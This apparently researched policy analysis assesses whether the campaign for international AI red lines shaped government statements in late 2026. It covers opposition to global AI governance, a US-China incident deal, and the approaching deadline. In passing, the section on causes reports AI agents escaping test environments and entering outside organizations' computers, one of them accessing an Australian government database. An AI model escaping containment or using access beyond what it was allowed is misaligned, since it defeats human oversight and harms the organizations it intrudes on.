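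At the close of the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He had already raised the idea in the general debate, but the deadline was new. He wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. Because the framework would manage risks rather than forbid them, governments could complete it without agreeing on a single red line. They could also include red lines in it, so the campaign has a proposal it can try to amend.

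### Opposition and reservations

In his speech to the Assembly, President Trump dismissed efforts to control AI internationally as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, while promising to watch the technology closely. The next day Michael Kratsios, who had delivered a similar message in 2025, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that the speed of progress was no reason for a pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China, by contrast, called for shared global governance.

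Trump and Kratsios objected mainly to who would be in charge, but Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to the rules themselves. He said that government control over AI innovation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and promised not to regulate in advance. A red line has to be set in advance to prevent irreversible harm, so the campaign has little to offer a government that holds this view. It could ask whether Milei would make an exception for biological weapons, which Argentina has already renounced by treaty.

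Nigeria's objection was more about emphasis. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, schools and farming. A short list of prohibitions would not interfere with these uses. Still, his speech shows that the Global Call's Nigerian signatories cannot be assumed to represent their government.

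Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Supporters of red lines need to answer this concern more than any other. At present, a limit on the most capable models would mostly restrict a few American and Chinese companies. As computing gets cheaper, developers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria will reach the same limit, and by then the first companies may have years of profits and experience. Many countries have made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

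The Finnish and Norwegian drafters had anticipated some of this. Their text rejects any widening of the gap between countries and promises access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign. The Global Call makes no such promise. India, which did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call at launch, insisted on each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its own goals. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, did not say whether that right has limits.

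### The US-China deal on incidents

The United States and China made a deal on AI incidents around the same time. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow" and places it alongside two larger efforts it might one day join: coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes.

These two governments could agree on the deal because it covers incidents, meaning things that have already gone wrong, such as an AI agent entering a foreign computer system. Each government has an interest in knowing whether the other caused an intrusion deliberately or lost control of a machine, because it might otherwise retaliate for an accident. They can cooperate on this without agreeing on which models companies may build and without a UN body, so Washington could accept the deal while rejecting global governance.

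The two governments behind the deal have an understanding on AI incidents but have announced no negotiation on limits, so the deal may not be a first step towards red lines. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and eight months later they signed their first limits on strategic arms. However, both of those agreements came out of the same talks, which had been going on since 1969.

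Incident reporting was the most popular proposal of late 2026. Stubb and Støre's coalition asked for it, as did Bengio, Altman, the signatories in Paris, and Guterres in Bridgetown. Governments can support it without deciding what to forbid, and companies can comply without changing their products. It may also help prepare for red lines. The Paris signatories want to align how they classify incidents, which means agreeing on what counts as a serious one. A list of behaviours that developers must report immediately would be similar to a list of red lines.

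### Did the campaign cause any of this?

No government document or official from these months appears to credit the Global Call. The Paris declaration is the most likely place to find such credit, because its signatories list the earlier efforts that helped prepare for it: the Hiroshima process on generative AI, the company commitments from Seoul, a G7 meeting on AI in Evian, the Security Council briefing and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The list includes that last call, which was seven weeks old, but not the Global Call, which had been public for more than a year and has an organizer based in the city where the leaders met.

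In the Finnish-Norwegian text, the signatories welcome "recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technology, without naming any. "Recently" is a poor fit for the Global Call, which was a year old by then, though the sentence might look like an indirect credit to it.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his reasons five days before the launch, in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He found it thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms. None of the three, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, had signed the Global Call. Støre said that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. He was therefore in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response. The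 Finnish president's office gave the same explanation and also cited warnings from researchers and Guterres.

The other likely cause is the incidents during the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and entered outside organizations' computers. The UN's Scientific Panel described one such case just as the Assembly's session opened. The Finnish-Norwegian signatories put these events before the executives' warnings in their text. On 23 September, two days after his name appeared on the call, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an AI agent had accessed a government database. He may have known about it when he signed, but he did not give it as a reason in the call.

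The two causes are difficult to separate because the incidents gave the executives' warnings much of their force. In that interview, however, Støre talked about the warnings and did not mention the incidents. His account is the most direct evidence of what prompted the coalition, and it suggests that governments were moved more by the warnings than by fear of escaped AI agents.

The timing also suggests that the campaign was not the main cause. Its organizers had spent a year talking to diplomats without getting a joint statement from governments, whereas the Finnish-Norwegian call appeared within days of Støre's interview. The call also lacks the campaign's prohibitions, the phrase "red lines" and the 2026 deadline, some trace of which one would expect if the campaign had shaped the text. The features the two texts share could plausibly have come from elsewhere. Guterres had supported an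 atomic-agency model for AI as early as 2023, as CeSIA itself points out, and the companies had accepted thresholds and outside evaluation in Seoul.

It is still reasonable to think the campaign had some indirect influence, since diplomats rarely credit a charity for an idea they got from it. The campaign names eight governments, counting the European Union as one, whose representatives came to its workshops. Four of them (the EU, Singapore, Canada and Denmark) backed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. Finland's foreign minister had opened AI Safety Connect in 2025, where the organizers presented red lines. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs that event and signed the Global Call, also signed the Paris declaration, as did Bengio for his organization LawZero.

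These contacts may have helped officials understand the warnings more quickly. But Norway, which initiated the appeal with Finland, is not on the campaign's list of workshop participants, and many other groups were briefing the same officials. CeSIA could point to a clearer echo among academics. Its newsletter describes a declaration in which 145 professors at German universities demanded binding safety rules and an international agreement with red lines. The German chancellor, Merz, signed a text that included neither.

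Anthony Aguirre, who had promoted the Global Call on a panel in 2025, approved of the leaders' calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

### The deadline

As of 6 December 2026, 25 days before the deadline, no agreement meets the campaign's demand. This is true even if the demand is read generously, so that any group of governments could meet it with a political statement naming a few things AI must never do or be used for. Governments signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris declaration in time, but neither text names any such prohibition.

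The General Assembly could in theory still pass a resolution on red lines, as it did on military AI in late December 2024. But no government appears to have proposed a draft this autumn, and diplomats will not negotiate one from scratch over Christmas.

The next scheduled opportunities all come after the deadline. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, the second Global Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May 2027, 123 days after the deadline, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to seek a single set of global principles and standards during the country's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan also wants to host an AI summit but has not set a date.

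Guterres's one-year period for a risk framework runs until late November 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that he is stepping down after a decade in office. His term ends on 31 December 2026, the same day as the campaign's deadline, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press governments for the framework.
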